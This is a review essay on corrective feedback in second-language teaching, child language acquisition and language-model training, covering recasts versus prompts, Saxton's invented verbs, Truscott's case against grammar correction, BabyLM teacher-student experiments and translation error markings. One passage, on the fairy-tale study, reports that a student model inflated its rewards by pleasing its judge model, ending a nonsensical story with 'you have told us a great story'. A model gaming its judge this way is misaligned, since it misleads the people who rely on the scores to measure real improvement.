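Lyster and Saito's 2010 analysis covered only classroom studies, 15 in total. Lyster and Ranta report that it found a medium effect for recasts and a large one for prompts. The difference was significant in comparisons of the same learners before and after the lessons. Those comparisons also include improvement from teaching, practice and repeated testing, so they isolate the effect of feedback less well than a comparison with a control group would.

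These findings are compatible, because recasts can be useful, as Mackey and Goo found, and still be less useful than prompts in classrooms. *Learning New Grammatical Structures in Task Based Language Learning* (2015) concludes from the meta-analyses that feedback generally helps, but that researchers still don't know which form works best under which conditions. A 2020 analysis of fifteen studies of Korean learners of English suggests that recasts may work better when the grammatical feature closely resembles one in the learner's first language.

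Sato warns that all such averages are based on relatively few experiments in second-language research, and that observational studies usually lack the statistics a meta-analysis needs.

#### Laboratories and classrooms

In a laboratory, a learner usually talks to one person, who can correct the same kind of error repeatedly. A recast is much easier to recognise there than in a class discussion, where a teacher also repeats learners' correct sentences.

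Like Lyster's classroom experiment, Lyster and Izquierdo's 2009 experiment was on French gender, but its 25 participants were adults who each received feedback from a researcher outside class. Burrill's *How Useful are Recasts?* reports that prompts and recasts had nearly equal results, with average scores of 3.11 for prompts and 3.16 for recasts on one picture-description test. Both the setting and the learners' age had changed, so either could explain why recasts did better than in the classroom experiment.

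Recasts can also do well in classrooms. Loewen and Philp (2006) observed 17 hours of lessons in which adults used English to discuss something other than grammar, and tested individual students on the errors their teachers had corrected. Burrill reports that students responded successfully to 83% of elicitations and 60% of recasts. But on the later test they got 50% of the elicited items and 59% of the recast items right, which was not a significant difference. Responding successfully in class was a poor guide to what students could do afterwards. The researchers gave no test before the lessons, so they couldn't tell how much anyone had improved.

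#### The delay before the test

In Ellis and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of explanation appeared only after two weeks. Burrill describes a similar result from Nassaji (2009), in which recasts and elicitations produced about the same scores at first, but elicitations produced higher scores later. An early advantage can also disappear. In Muranoi's 2000 experiment with 114 Japanese college students, some received recasts and requests to repeat themselves during a task, followed by a grammar explanation. Others received the same feedback but discussed only meaning afterwards. The explanation group scored higher on the first test, but its advantage was gone five weeks later.

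A longer delay before testing therefore doesn't consistently favour either kind of feedback. In Muranoi's experiment the explanation came after the task, whereas the teacher in Ellis and colleagues' experiment gave it immediately after each error, which might explain some of the difference in results. But a test on the following day can give a misleading ranking.

### The 2013 dispute

In *The case against the case against recasts* (2013), Goo and Mackey challenged the research comparing recasts with prompts. They pointed to more than 60 studies of interaction, many with positive results for recasts, and argued that the small number favouring other feedback had serious design problems. They thought researchers should stop comparing recasts and prompts because the two are so different. Lyster and Ranta replied in the same journal issue.

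#### Practice

A prompt pushes the learner to try again and a recast usually doesn't, so if the prompt group does better, the reason could be the extra practice more than the information in the feedback. Lyster and Ranta answer that a comparison is meant to find out which treatment helps learners more. That is a good answer for a teacher, because practice is part of what a prompt provides.

It is less satisfactory for anyone who wants to know whether learners learn more from negative evidence than from positive evidence, and Goo and Mackey's objection still holds on that question. It also limits how far the results apply to language models, which get no such practice from a low score.

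The best counterexample to Lyster and Ranta is Lyster and Izquierdo's experiment. Learners could try again after prompts but not after recasts, yet the two groups did equally well at the end. So extra practice does not guarantee an advantage. But it may be that recasts gave learners more useful information and the extra practice after prompts made up for it.

Goo had tried to remove the problem in an earlier experiment, reported in *Corrective Feedback and Working Memory Capacity in Interaction-Driven L2 Learning* (2012), by making all learners move on without trying again. One group received recasts, and the other received an explanation of why English speakers say "Who do you think came?" and not "Who do you think that came?" According to Lyster and Ranta, the recast group did no better than the explanation group. In a 2016 replication, Goo found that explanation worked better than recasts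 when learners spoke, but not when they judged whether sentences were grammatical. This suggests that explanation can have an advantage of its own, at least in speech.

Lyster and Ranta have reservations about the 2012 experiment. The exercises were fill-in-the-blank questions, and the teacher repeated one rule after every error, which few teachers would do. The control group also didn't do the exercises, so its lower scores could be due to less exposure to the grammar. The same criticism applies to Ellis and colleagues' control class, though it doesn't affect their comparison of recasts with explanation.

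#### Several prompts against one recast

Goo and Mackey also objected that experiments such as Lyster's compared several kinds of prompt with a single kind of recast. Lyster and Ranta replied that the prompt groups received more variety but no more feedback overall, and that recasts vary as well. They accepted that variety may have made the prompts more effective. This part of the objection therefore holds, and Lyster's experiment cannot show which kind of prompt worked or whether any single kind would have worked better than recasts. Ellis and colleagues avoided the problem by using one kind of feedback in each class, as did Carroll and Swain.

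#### Lessons and prior knowledge

The objection to combining feedback with grammar lessons is weaker. In Lyster's experiment, the recast, prompt and no-feedback groups all had the same kind of lessons, so the lessons alone can't explain why one group did better than another. If anything, lessons on grammatical gender should have made pupils more likely to notice a recast of a wrong article.

Lyster and Ranta also show that Goo and Mackey applied their standards unevenly. Goo and Mackey cited a 1998 classroom experiment by Doughty and Varela in support of recasts. In that experiment, the teacher first repeated the student's error with emphasis and supplied a recast only if the student failed to correct it. This is a prompt followed by a recast, so we can learn little from the experiment about recasts on their own. In a laboratory experiment by Long, Inagaki and Ortega in the same year, learners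 in the recast condition translated an instruction into the new language and then heard a recast, while those in the other condition repeated a model sentence. The extra effort of translating could have helped the recast group.

Goo and Mackey wanted experiments to use forms that learners had never met, without teaching those forms first. Lyster and Ranta reasonably ask how a learner could attempt such a form in conversation and so receive feedback on it. Much language teaching also consists of making half-known forms more reliable. Prior knowledge of a form doesn't invalidate a comparison between similar groups, but it limits what the comparison shows. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether feedback helps people acquire a completely new structure.

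Lyster and Ranta cite a 2006 experiment by Ammar and Spada that compared recasts with prompts, which leave the learner to work out the right form. Among young learners of English, the two worked equally well for pupils who had scored high on the first test. Pupils with low scores learned more from prompts. A low score needn't mean that a pupil knew nothing about the form, but the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that weaker learners need to hear the answer.

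## Children who heard the correct form with and without their error

In an experiment published in 1997, Saxton used six invented irregular past tense forms with 36 children, whose average age was five. Young children tend to add *-ed* to new verbs, so irregular verbs readily lead to errors. Because Saxton had invented the forms, no child could have learned them at home.

In a made-up example, the verb *plim* has the past tense *plam*. In one condition, a child says "He plimmed it" and an adult replies "He plam it." In the other, the child hears "He plam it" as ordinary input, not as a reply to an error. Each child took part in both conditions, so the result can't be due to one group having quicker learners.

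Saxton found that the children reproduced the irregular form more often, and persisted with their error less often, when they heard the correct form straight after their own mistake.

Saxton's explanation, which he calls contrast theory, is that a child who hears the two forms side by side can see that they conflict, and so has a reason to reject the wrong one. Hearing "plam" alone shows that people say "plam", but it doesn't rule out "plimmed", since English has both "dreamed" and "dreamt". When an adult immediately replaces "plimmed" with "plam" while clearly meaning the same thing, the child learns that one form should replace the other.

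Saxton calls the adult's reply "negative evidence", although the adult never says anything was wrong. Language teachers would call such a reply a recast. Saxton uses "negative feedback" for a reply that hints at a problem without supplying the right form, as a classroom prompt does.

The two conditions resemble the choice between training a model on an edit pair and training it on the corrected text alone. The analogy is loose, because SFT on the corrected text also lowers the probability of the wrong word. Gary Marcus and colleagues proposed in 1992 that something similar happens in children, with a firmly remembered irregular form blocking the regular rule. If so, a child who heard "plam" often enough would eventually stop saying "plimmed" without any correction, and contrast might only make this happen sooner.

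The experiment also does not establish why the correction worked. A child who has just tried to describe an action is already thinking about that verb, so the right form may be easier to notice. Leeman's results with university students of Spanish gave some support to this explanation. Because Saxton tested immediate effects, some of the children may have been repeating what they had just heard.

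### Do parents correct grammar?

Researchers had long disagreed about whether children receive useful corrections. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents' approval depended more on whether a child's statement was true than on whether it was grammatical. In a well-known example, a girl said of her mother, "He a girl," and her mother replied, "That's right." A child who hears approval of a whole sentence therefore faces the same credit-assignment problem as a model trained on rankings of whole answers.

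Later studies found subtler differences in how parents reply to faulty and correct sentences. For example, parents rephrase faulty ones more often. Some researchers concluded that children might need much less innate knowledge of grammar than linguists had supposed. Marcus argued in 1993 that this feedback was too noisy to be necessary. Parents let many errors pass and rephrase many correct sentences, so a child can learn little from a single reply. He estimated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word more than 85 times to be reasonably sure it was ungrammatical. He also argued that no type of feedback reached all children, at all ages, for all kinds of error.

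Marcus's estimate treats each reply as unreliable evidence of whether the child's sentence was correct. But if a child says "mouses" and a parent answers "Yes, those are mice," the reply also contains the right word in place of the wrong one. A child who compares the two words doesn't need to count replies. The estimate is therefore a much weaker objection to contrast theory than to the idea that children learn from how often parents rephrase what they say.

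Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied recordings of five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. They argue that parents often rephrase what a child said to check what the child meant. Since the wording changes but the meaning stays the same, the child can infer that the parent is offering a correction and see where the error was.

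According to *Conversation et Reformulation dans l'Acquisition du Langage*, which draws on the same research, adults reformulate 40% to 60% of the errors children make before the age of three and a half, whether in pronunciation, word endings, vocabulary or syntax. In one example, a French two-year-old said that a lorry had "neus" instead of "pneus" (tyres). The mother agreed and said "pneus" twice, and the child repeated it.

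It is often harder to tell whether the child has noticed. An American boy, Abe, also two, said "the plant didn't cried". His father asked whether the plant had cried, and Abe said no. The father then said, "oh. the plant didn't cry," and Abe answered "uh-huh". Abe was clearly checking whether his father had understood him, but his answer doesn't show whether he noticed the change from "cried" to "cry".

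The children in Saxton's experiment responded to the contrast, which partly answers the objection that even frequent corrections would achieve nothing if children ignored them. But corrections can't be the only way people learn what is ungrammatical. Adults reject a sentence like "The funny clown chuckled Lisa", although probably no one ever corrected them for using *chuckle* that way.

### A student model with a teacher

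Researchers can't raise a child without corrections as an experiment, but they can train the same small language model with and without them. Ma, Wang and Chai (2024) did this in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, starting from random parameters. The model being trained, called the student, received the first five tokens of a sentence and wrote a continuation, called a trial. A fully trained model of the same kind then continued the same five tokens, and its continuation was called a demonstration.

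Another model scored both texts by estimating how far into training a model would usually be when it wrote something of that quality. If the estimate is step $\hat{n}$ and the student is at step $n$, the reward is

$$r = \log\frac{\hat{n}}{n}$$

Text typical of step 5,000 therefore receives a reward of $\log 10$ when the student is at step 500 and a penalty of the same size when the student is at step 50,000. The student alternated three steps of ordinary next-token training with one step of reinforcement learning on the scored texts.

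The researchers compared this method with ordinary training and with versions that left out either the trials or the demonstrations. They ran each version five times on BookCorpus and five times on the BabyLM corpus, which contains more transcribed speech. For each word, they found the training step at which the student model's surprisal had fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level. The table converts their averages from logarithms to approximate numbers of steps.

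| Training | BabyLM, common words | BabyLM, children's early words | BookCorpus, common words | BookCorpus, children's early words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 870 | 850 | 790 | 1,000 |
| With trials | 790 | 720 | 930 | 1,120 |
| With demonstrations | 400 | 300 | 320 | 460 |
| With both | 130 | 130 | 130 | 290 |

Trials alone made little difference, but adding them to demonstrations sped up early learning considerably. This advantage had disappeared by the end of training, when the students had about the same vocabulary with either method and scored 67.5% and 67.2% on a set of language-understanding tasks. Under a stricter measure that averaged several thresholds, demonstrations alone beat the combination on children's early words in BookCorpus.

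When the researchers kept 40 words out of the demonstrations, the student learned those words more slowly. For common words in BookCorpus, learning took about 1,260 steps, compared with 1,050 in ordinary training.

In what Ma and colleagues call corrective feedback, the teacher wrote its own continuation without access to the student's trial, so the two texts were more like a ranked pair than an edit pair. In preliminary experiments, sentences from the training corpus worked about as well as the teacher's demonstrations, so the benefit didn't depend on a teacher responding to the student's errors.

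Another test replaced the reinforcement learning with next-token training on the same trials and demonstrations. The student then learned no faster than with ordinary training, which suggests that the scores mattered. But this version also trained the student to imitate its own poor early attempts. A fairer comparison with learning from corrected text alone would have used next-token training on only the demonstrations.

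The researchers warn against applying their results to children, who receive far fewer demonstrations and much noisier feedback.

### Corrections in the BabyLM challenge

A closer counterpart to Saxton's experiment comes from the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. In 2025 the organisers added a track in which models could learn from a teacher. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) describe the example system they built for this track. A GPT-2 student continued passages from the corpus, and a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, revised each continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student trained first on the revised text, then on pairs that ranked each revision above the student's own continuation. The second stage used SimPO, a method related to DPO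 that doesn't need a starting model for comparison.

*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) lists this system's scores beside those of a GPT-2 that had only ordinary training.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training on corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring the grammatical sentence of two | 74.9% | 72.2% |
| Keeping track of objects in a text | 31.5% | 28.1% |
| Language understanding, after further training | 52.2% | 50.4% |
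| Basic world knowledge | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Nouns from invented adjectives (correlation with people's choices) | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Past tenses of invented verbs (correlation with people's choices) | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Corrections left most scores unchanged or slightly lower. The exception is the past tense test, which resembles Saxton's task. It measures whether a model and a group of people favour the same past tense for a made-up verb such as *veed*, which could become "veeded", "ved" or "vode". The corrected model agreed with people more, but still weakly. These correlations can also vary a lot without corrections. Mayer Martins and colleagues gave another GPT-2 ordinary training with somewhat different settings, and it scored 0.70 on the adjective test, compared with the 0.50 in the table.

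The comparison can't show whether seeing its own errors helped the student, because no version of the student trained on the revised texts without the pairs. The teacher had also learned from far more text than the student was allowed. In the early rounds the student could barely form a sentence, so the teacher must have been replacing its continuations more than editing them.

Salhan and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, come closer to separating the two signals. They trained small models for conversation, using preference methods in some experiments and only a teacher's demonstrations in another. The demonstrations alone brought only limited gains. But they also came with vocabulary restrictions, so the experiments differed in more than whether training included a worse answer, and the researchers call for better-controlled tests.

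The worse answer in a pair also has to be informative. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on conversations between children and caregivers, then used DPO on 18,000 pairs. Each pair contained a child's real reply, marked as better, and a random reply of the same length from elsewhere in the data. The model's accuracy at picking the real reply in new pairs rose from 64.3% to 68.4%, but its score on a standard grammar test fell from 56.1% to 55.6%. A random reply is usually wrong because it is off the subject, so the model could learn little about grammar from these pairs.

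#### Scores without corrections

Mayer Martins and colleagues gave their student model no corrected text. It wrote the continuation of a fairy tale 331,200 times, and a teacher model scored each attempt for readability, coherence and creativity. After this practice, a student that had first read 90 million words scored better than one that had read 500 million words without practicing. The researchers equate one million words of interaction with 410 million words of reading, but their count of interaction leaves out the roughly 20 million words that the student wrote itself. In the version that had read the most, the grammar score rose only from 77.52% to 77.53%.

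The same teacher supplied the rewards and judged the improvement, so the student could score higher by matching the teacher's preferences. The highest-scoring story from the version trained on the most text makes little sense, but it includes the phrase "you have told us a great story".

Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi based their reward on parents' behaviour instead. They used recorded conversations to predict which of a model's sentences would make a parent ask for clarification. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) describes a version in which a sentence likely to prompt such a question scores 0 and any other sentence scores 1. Padovani and colleagues report that Nikolaus and Fourtassi's model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences after this training, but that its results on grammar benchmarks were mixed or unchanged.

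## Marking errors or correcting them

Unlike a brief spoken correction, a written one lets pupils compare their own sentence with the teacher's changes. A teacher who crosses out a wrong word and writes the right one above it produces the classroom equivalent of an edit pair. A teacher can also underline the wrong word and leave the pupil to replace it. This is the equivalent of error marking, which highlights the wrong words in an output without supplying the right ones.

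### Feedback on essays

In 2003 Jean Chandler compared four kinds of feedback for college students learning to write in English. The teacher corrected each error, underlined it, described its type, or both underlined and described it. The students revised their drafts and went on to new assignments. Correction and plain underlining both reduced errors in later writing significantly more than descriptions did, even when the descriptions came with underlining. It is unclear why adding a description would make underlining less effective.

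Correction produced the most accurate revisions. Underlining took the teacher less time on the first draft, but correction took less time over several drafts, presumably because errors that students couldn't fix reappeared in the next draft. Students preferred correction because it was quick and easy for them, although they thought they learned more by fixing errors themselves.

Underlining an error helps only students who can work out what is wrong. Truscott (1996), in *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes*, cites a 1987 study by Frantzen and Rissel in which learners usually could not tell what an error was, even when they knew exactly where it was.

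For *Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing* (2012), Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken worked with 268 pupils at Dutch secondary schools. The pupils were about 14, and most came from Moroccan, Turkish or Surinamese backgrounds. Each wrote a text on a biology topic. The researchers had randomly divided every class into four groups, and a week later each group did something different:

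- revised the text with every error corrected (direct feedback)
- revised it with a code at each error, but no right answers (indirect feedback)
- revised it with no feedback
- wrote a new text instead.

All the pupils wrote new texts one week and four weeks later. Both feedback groups wrote more accurately than the other two groups, but only direct correction improved grammar in new writing. The codes helped most with other errors, such as word choice. One possible reason is that pupils can often think of a better word once they know one is badly chosen, but can't apply a rule of Dutch grammar they don't know, however clearly the teacher marks the error.

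Van Beuningen, De Jong and colleagues (2019), in *The effectiveness of comprehensive corrective feedback in improving L2 written accuracy*, add that indirect feedback had produced the larger gains by the last test, so its effect may have lasted longer. But pupils given codes also practised finding answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having the answer. Goo and Mackey raised the same complication about classroom prompts.

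### The case against correcting grammar

In a 1996 article, Truscott argued that teachers should stop correcting grammar altogether in second-language writing classes. He said that research had found correction ineffective, that this was unsurprising given how people learn languages, and that correction did harm. He did not object to comments on content or organisation.

The most relevant study Truscott reviewed is by Robb, Ross and Shortreed (1986), because it compared four groups of students who received different amounts of information about their errors. The first group saw the correct forms, the second saw codes for the type and place of each error, the third saw only highlighting, and the fourth saw only a count of the errors in each line. All the students rewrote their compositions, and at the end of the course the researchers found no significant differences in writing ability between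 the groups. Truscott reasoned that if the extra information were useful, the groups that received more of it should have improved more.

That is a fair challenge to the view that a correction must teach more than a marking. It is weaker evidence against feedback in general, because every group got some. Truscott treated the students who saw only the error counts as if they had received no feedback, but a student who knows that a line contains two errors, and has to rewrite it, may well find them.

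Other studies in the review did include students who received no corrections. Semke followed learners of German for ten weeks, and Kepner followed learners of Spanish for twelve. In both studies, students who received only comments on content wrote as accurately as those whose teachers corrected their errors, and did better on some other measures. In a study by Sheppard, students who received feedback on errors came to use fewer subordinate clauses, which Sheppard attributed to fear of making mistakes.

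Van Beuningen and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test these claims. They compared correction with extra writing practice, which Truscott had suggested might be a better use of the time, and found that correction worked better. They also measured the complexity of the pupils' sentences and the variety of their vocabulary, and found no sign that correction made the writing simpler.

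Bitchener and Knoch (2009), in *The Contribution of Written Corrective Feedback to Language Development*, corrected learners of English once and followed them for ten months. The corrections covered only two uses of articles, *a* for something new and *the* for something already mentioned. One group received only corrections, a second also received a written explanation, and a third received both written and spoken explanations. According to *Written corrective feedback studies*, all three did better than a group without feedback on all four later tests, and the explanations made no difference. A replication by Ekiert and di Gennaro only partly confirmed the results.

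In an interview with Mohebbi (2021), *25 years on, the written error correction debate continues*, Truscott said that many of the favourable experiments were too narrow or artificial to be of much use to teachers. He also pointed out that in the meta-analyses, the strongest results came from studies that gave feedback once and the weakest from those that gave it repeatedly over a long period. He argued that if correction worked, more of it should not work less well. Truscott's *The effectiveness of error correction* similarly concludes that studies under realistic teaching conditions have found correction ineffective.

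Bruton (2009) also insists on distinguishing improvements to a draft from improvements in the student's writing ability. *Designing research into the effects of grammar correction in L2 writing* discusses an experiment by Truscott and Hsu in which students made fewer errors when they rewrote corrected drafts, but the benefit did not carry over to a new piece of writing.

The controlled experiments rule out Truscott's strongest claim, that no study shows any useful effect. Van Beuningen and colleagues corrected all kinds of errors and still found a benefit in new writing. But they gave feedback only once, used researchers instead of the usual teachers, and tested the pupils only four weeks later. Neither their study nor Bitchener and Knoch's shows how a year of corrected essays would affect pupils' writing.

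### Timing translators

Machine translation allows a more direct comparison of marking and correcting, because researchers can time the annotators and then train copies of one model on each kind of feedback. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) made this comparison in *Correct Me If You Can* by adapting an English-to-German system to TED talks. The system was a recurrent network, an older design than today's language models, already trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs from general sources.

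The researchers hired ten native German speakers with advanced English, eight of whom were studying translation or interpreting. Each worked through 300 translated sentences, correcting 100 and marking the wrong words in another 100. For the last 100, they chose whether to mark or correct each sentence.

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one, and 42 more clicks and keystrokes. The researchers estimated the extra time at 42 seconds, after adjusting for annotator, talk and sentence length. From these figures, a marking probably took about 10 seconds and a correction about 50. Everyone corrected first and marked second, so practice may have made marking look a little quicker than it was, but it is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

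The paper overstates its results when it concludes that marking took "several orders of magnitude less human annotation effort". One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and marking took a fifth of the time that correcting did. Even on the most favourable measure, actions per character, the difference was a factor of twenty (0.03 for markings and 0.6 for corrections).

When annotators could choose between marking errors and correcting them, they chose marking for 62% of the sentences. Afterwards, 60% of the annotators said they generally preferred correcting, although marking earned them more per hour. Several chose correcting when a translation needed extra words or a different word order, since they couldn't mark a word that wasn't there.

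### Training on marked words

For corrections, the researchers used ordinary SFT on the corrected text. They did not pair it with the original translation, as later work on post-edits has done. For markings, they trained on the model's own translation and gave each token a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mark}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t} \delta_t \,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

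Here $y$ is the translation the model wrote, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. The weight $\delta_t$ is 0.5 for a token the annotator left alone and −0.5 for one they marked. (The paper writes the formula without its minus sign, as a quantity to maximise.) Training therefore makes the unmarked tokens more likely and the marked tokens less likely. Earlier work had used weights of 1 and 0, which reward the unmarked tokens and ignore the marked ones.

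The Everest answer shows how much less a marking conveys than a correction. The model had given the wrong year, 1954, a probability of 0.6 and the right one, 1953, 0.1. If an annotator marks "1954", the loss pushes its score down with a force of 0.2, which is half of one minus 0.6. The other tokens in the vocabulary share a total upward push of 0.2 in proportion to their probabilities, so 1953 gets 0.05. SFT on the corrected answer pushed 1953 up with a force of 0.9. If 1953 had started with a very low probability, the marking would hardly have raised its score.

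Negative weights also need some care, because training could go on suppressing a marked word long after the model had stopped using it. The downward push gets stronger as the word becomes less likely, and the loss has no lower limit. DPO's push on a pair, by contrast, weakens once the model ranks the two outputs correctly.

The researchers trained the model on either 1,035 corrections or 1,042 markings and compared its translations of the talks with independent human translations. TER counts the edits needed to turn the model's translation into the human one, so lower is better. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two share, and METEOR also gives credit for related words, so higher is better for both.

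| Training | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All the corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Markings, weights 0.5 and −0.5 | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Markings, weights 1 and 0 | 57.5 | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| Random markings | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |

Training on about a thousand marked sentences worked as well as training on about a thousand corrected ones on TER and BLEU, and slightly worse on METEOR. One fifth of the corrections took about as much work as all the markings, so comparing those two sets is fairer for anyone paying annotators. In that comparison, the markings were better by half a point on TER and BLEU and tied on METEOR.

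The researchers also trained on subsets of different sizes and plotted translation quality against annotation time. Marking was more efficient from about 20,000 seconds of annotation, or five and a half hours. This is hard to reconcile with the other timings, because marking all 1,042 sentences at about 10 seconds each would have taken only about three hours.

Three bilingual raters gave corrections a small advantage. They compared new translations with the original model's, leaving out those that had stayed the same. They judged 49% better and 35% worse after training on corrections, compared with 43% better and 36% worse after training on markings. But they looked at only 120 translations from each model, so the difference may be due to chance.

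It is doubtful that the model learned much from individual words. Random markings produced 0.5 of the 1.2-point improvement in TER and more than half of the improvement in METEOR, so some of the benefit came from further training on translations of TED talks, regardless of what the annotators had marked.

The researchers also reduced each annotated sentence to a single number and applied it as a weight to every word of the model's translation. Numbers derived from the corrections gave exactly the same scores as training on the corrected text, and numbers derived from the markings did only slightly worse than the markings themselves. On this evidence, a rough grade for each sentence was worth almost as much as knowing which words were wrong. (As printed, the formula gives the most weight to the sentences with the most errors, which may be a slip in the paper. If it isn't, even the grades can't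 explain the improvement.)

The correct words might have mattered more in a larger or more sensitive test. TER scores span only 1.2 points, from no training to the best result. The researchers also suspect that comparison with independent translations penalised corrections unfairly, because annotators had made acceptable changes that moved the text further from those translations.

### What correctors changed and what they missed

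Annotators correcting translations changed more than twice as many words as were marked by annotators marking errors. Correctors left only 3 sentences (0.3%) untouched, while markers left 273 (26%). The original translations were of similar quality in both sets.

Part of this gap comes from over-editing, or changing text that was already adequate. The system had translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald". An annotator rightly replaced *dicker*, which means thick like a book, with a form of *dicht* (dense), but also needlessly changed "Es war" ("It was") to the wordier "Es handelte sich um". SFT would teach the model both changes. An annotator who only has to mark the wrong words is less likely to mark "Es war", which was already correct.

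The gap also includes real errors that markers could not record, such as missing words. In one sentence the system left out "ordinarily", and the marker had no way to mark the omission. So the true share of acceptable translations must lie between 0.3% and 26%, unless markers also missed errors they could have marked, as they sometimes did.

Correctors missed errors too, especially when the translation read smoothly. Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect, after the game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. When a speaker mentioned a program called cadnano, the system wrote "Caboano", and the corrector left the wrong name in. Another speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The system translated "today" as the time of looking, and the corrector followed that reading and changed it to "daily".

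SFT then reinforces "Caboano", as it does any error an editor overlooks. The weighted loss also reinforces it if the annotator left the name unmarked. An edit pair would be safer in this one respect, because the mistake would appear in both versions and its effect would largely cancel out.

Whether they marked errors or corrected them, annotators couldn't fix what the text didn't reveal. For example, translating "I am a nomadic artist" into German requires a masculine or feminine noun. The speaker was a woman, but the annotators saw only part of each talk's transcript and no video, so the masculine form stayed in the translation.

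### Markings in a model's prompt

Current language models can also use error markings in their prompts (the text they receive as input) without further training. Berger, Riezler and colleagues tested this on software documentation in *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024). Three professional translators marked errors in German translations by Llama 13B, a small open model. The researchers then put tags around the marked words and asked Llama to correct its translations. They also tested GPT-3.5, a larger model from OpenAI.

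Each prompt included five similar sentences with their faulty translations and human reference translations. These examples could supply the correction that an error marking leaves out. In one case, the model translated "environment variable", a setting in a computer system, as *Umweltvariable*, using the German word for the natural environment. The annotator marked the error, and the model replaced it with the correct term, *Umgebungsvariable*, which appeared in one of the examples.

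| | Llama, no markings | Llama, markings | GPT-3.5, no markings | GPT-3.5, markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked words edited | 7.3% | 14.8% | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Other words edited | 1.8% | 3.6% | 15.9% | 13.9% |
| BLEU | 29.8 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 39.3 |

Marking the errors doubled the rate at which Llama edited them, but Llama still left about 85% of them unchanged. It also edited twice as many of the unmarked words, so some of the effect may have come from more editing overall. Three of the researchers then inspected 100 sentences with many edits to marked words. They judged Llama's corrections right 67% of the time with markings and 32% without. Because the sentences were chosen for those edits, the figures don't describe Llama's usual performance.

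GPT-3.5 gained little from the markings because it found most of the errors without them. With markings, it mainly changed fewer of the words that the translators had accepted. Both models are several generations old, and a stronger model might need markings even less for obvious mistakes. It might still need them for a company's preferred terms, which it couldn't work out just from knowing German well.

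### How much annotators agree

Feedback that varies from one person to the next is harder to learn from. In an early attempt, researchers trained a translation system on 148,000 star ratings that shoppers had given to translated product titles. The system did not improve, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) therefore tested whether people are more consistent when they rate translations or when they rank them.

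Two systems each translated 400 German sentences from TED talks into English. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others saw them in pairs and chose the better one or said they had no preference. Some items appeared twice to test whether each person gave consistent answers.

The table shows the results alongside those from the 2020 experiment. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

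| Feedback | Agreement between people | Agreement of a person with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (2018) | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, adjusted for each rater (2018) | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Rankings (2018) | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Markings (2020) | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Corrections (2020) | 0.54 | 0.82 |

Ratings and rankings were about equally reliable. Ratings were more reliable only after the researchers adjusted for some people giving higher or more varied scores than others, and the difference was not statistically significant. People were more consistent with themselves when ranking than when rating, but that difference wasn't significant either. They also found ranking slightly easier.

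Rankings were hardest when both translations were bad in similar ways. In one pair, the speaker had called herself a patients' advocate. One translation had "The other hat i worn at my work" and turned her into "a patient woman", while the other had "The other hat i've carried in my work" but rendered her role roughly correctly as "the patient's lawyer". A judge has to decide how much each mistake matters, and a verdict of no preference doesn't show whether both translations were good or both were poor. Raters also found it hard to weigh different errors against each other, especially in long sentences with one serious mistake.

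Annotators agreed no more on markings than on ratings or rankings, but they agreed much more on corrections. To put markings and corrections on the same scale, the 2020 experiment compared only the share of words that each person had marked or changed in a sentence, so the result doesn't show that annotators disagreed about which words were wrong. Two people who marked the same number of words would be in perfect agreement even if they marked completely different ones. Agreement would be low if two people marked the same worst error but one was stricter about the rest.

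Differences in strictness probably explain some of the low figure for markings. In a trial round for the 2024 experiment, Berger and colleagues found that agreement among their professional translators, measured by alpha, was 0.31 on the share of words marked and 0.47 on the individual words. Even after the researchers had discussed the results with them, one translator marked 19% of the words in an average sentence, while the other two marked about 10%.

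Reliability also doesn't determine how much a model can learn. In the 2018 experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues trained one scoring model on the ratings and another on the rankings, then used each to train a translation system by reinforcement learning. The system's BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings and to 27.8 with the rankings, a small but significant difference.

The researchers attribute the advantage of ratings to their reliability, but their simulation suggests another reason. They replaced the students with an automatic measure, which is perfectly consistent, and derived both ratings and rankings from it. The ratings still did better, scoring 28.2 to the rankings' 27.8. The rankings had two disadvantages that more consistent judges would not have removed. There were half as many of them as ratings, and each only compared one translation with another, whereas a rating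 placed a translation on a common scale.

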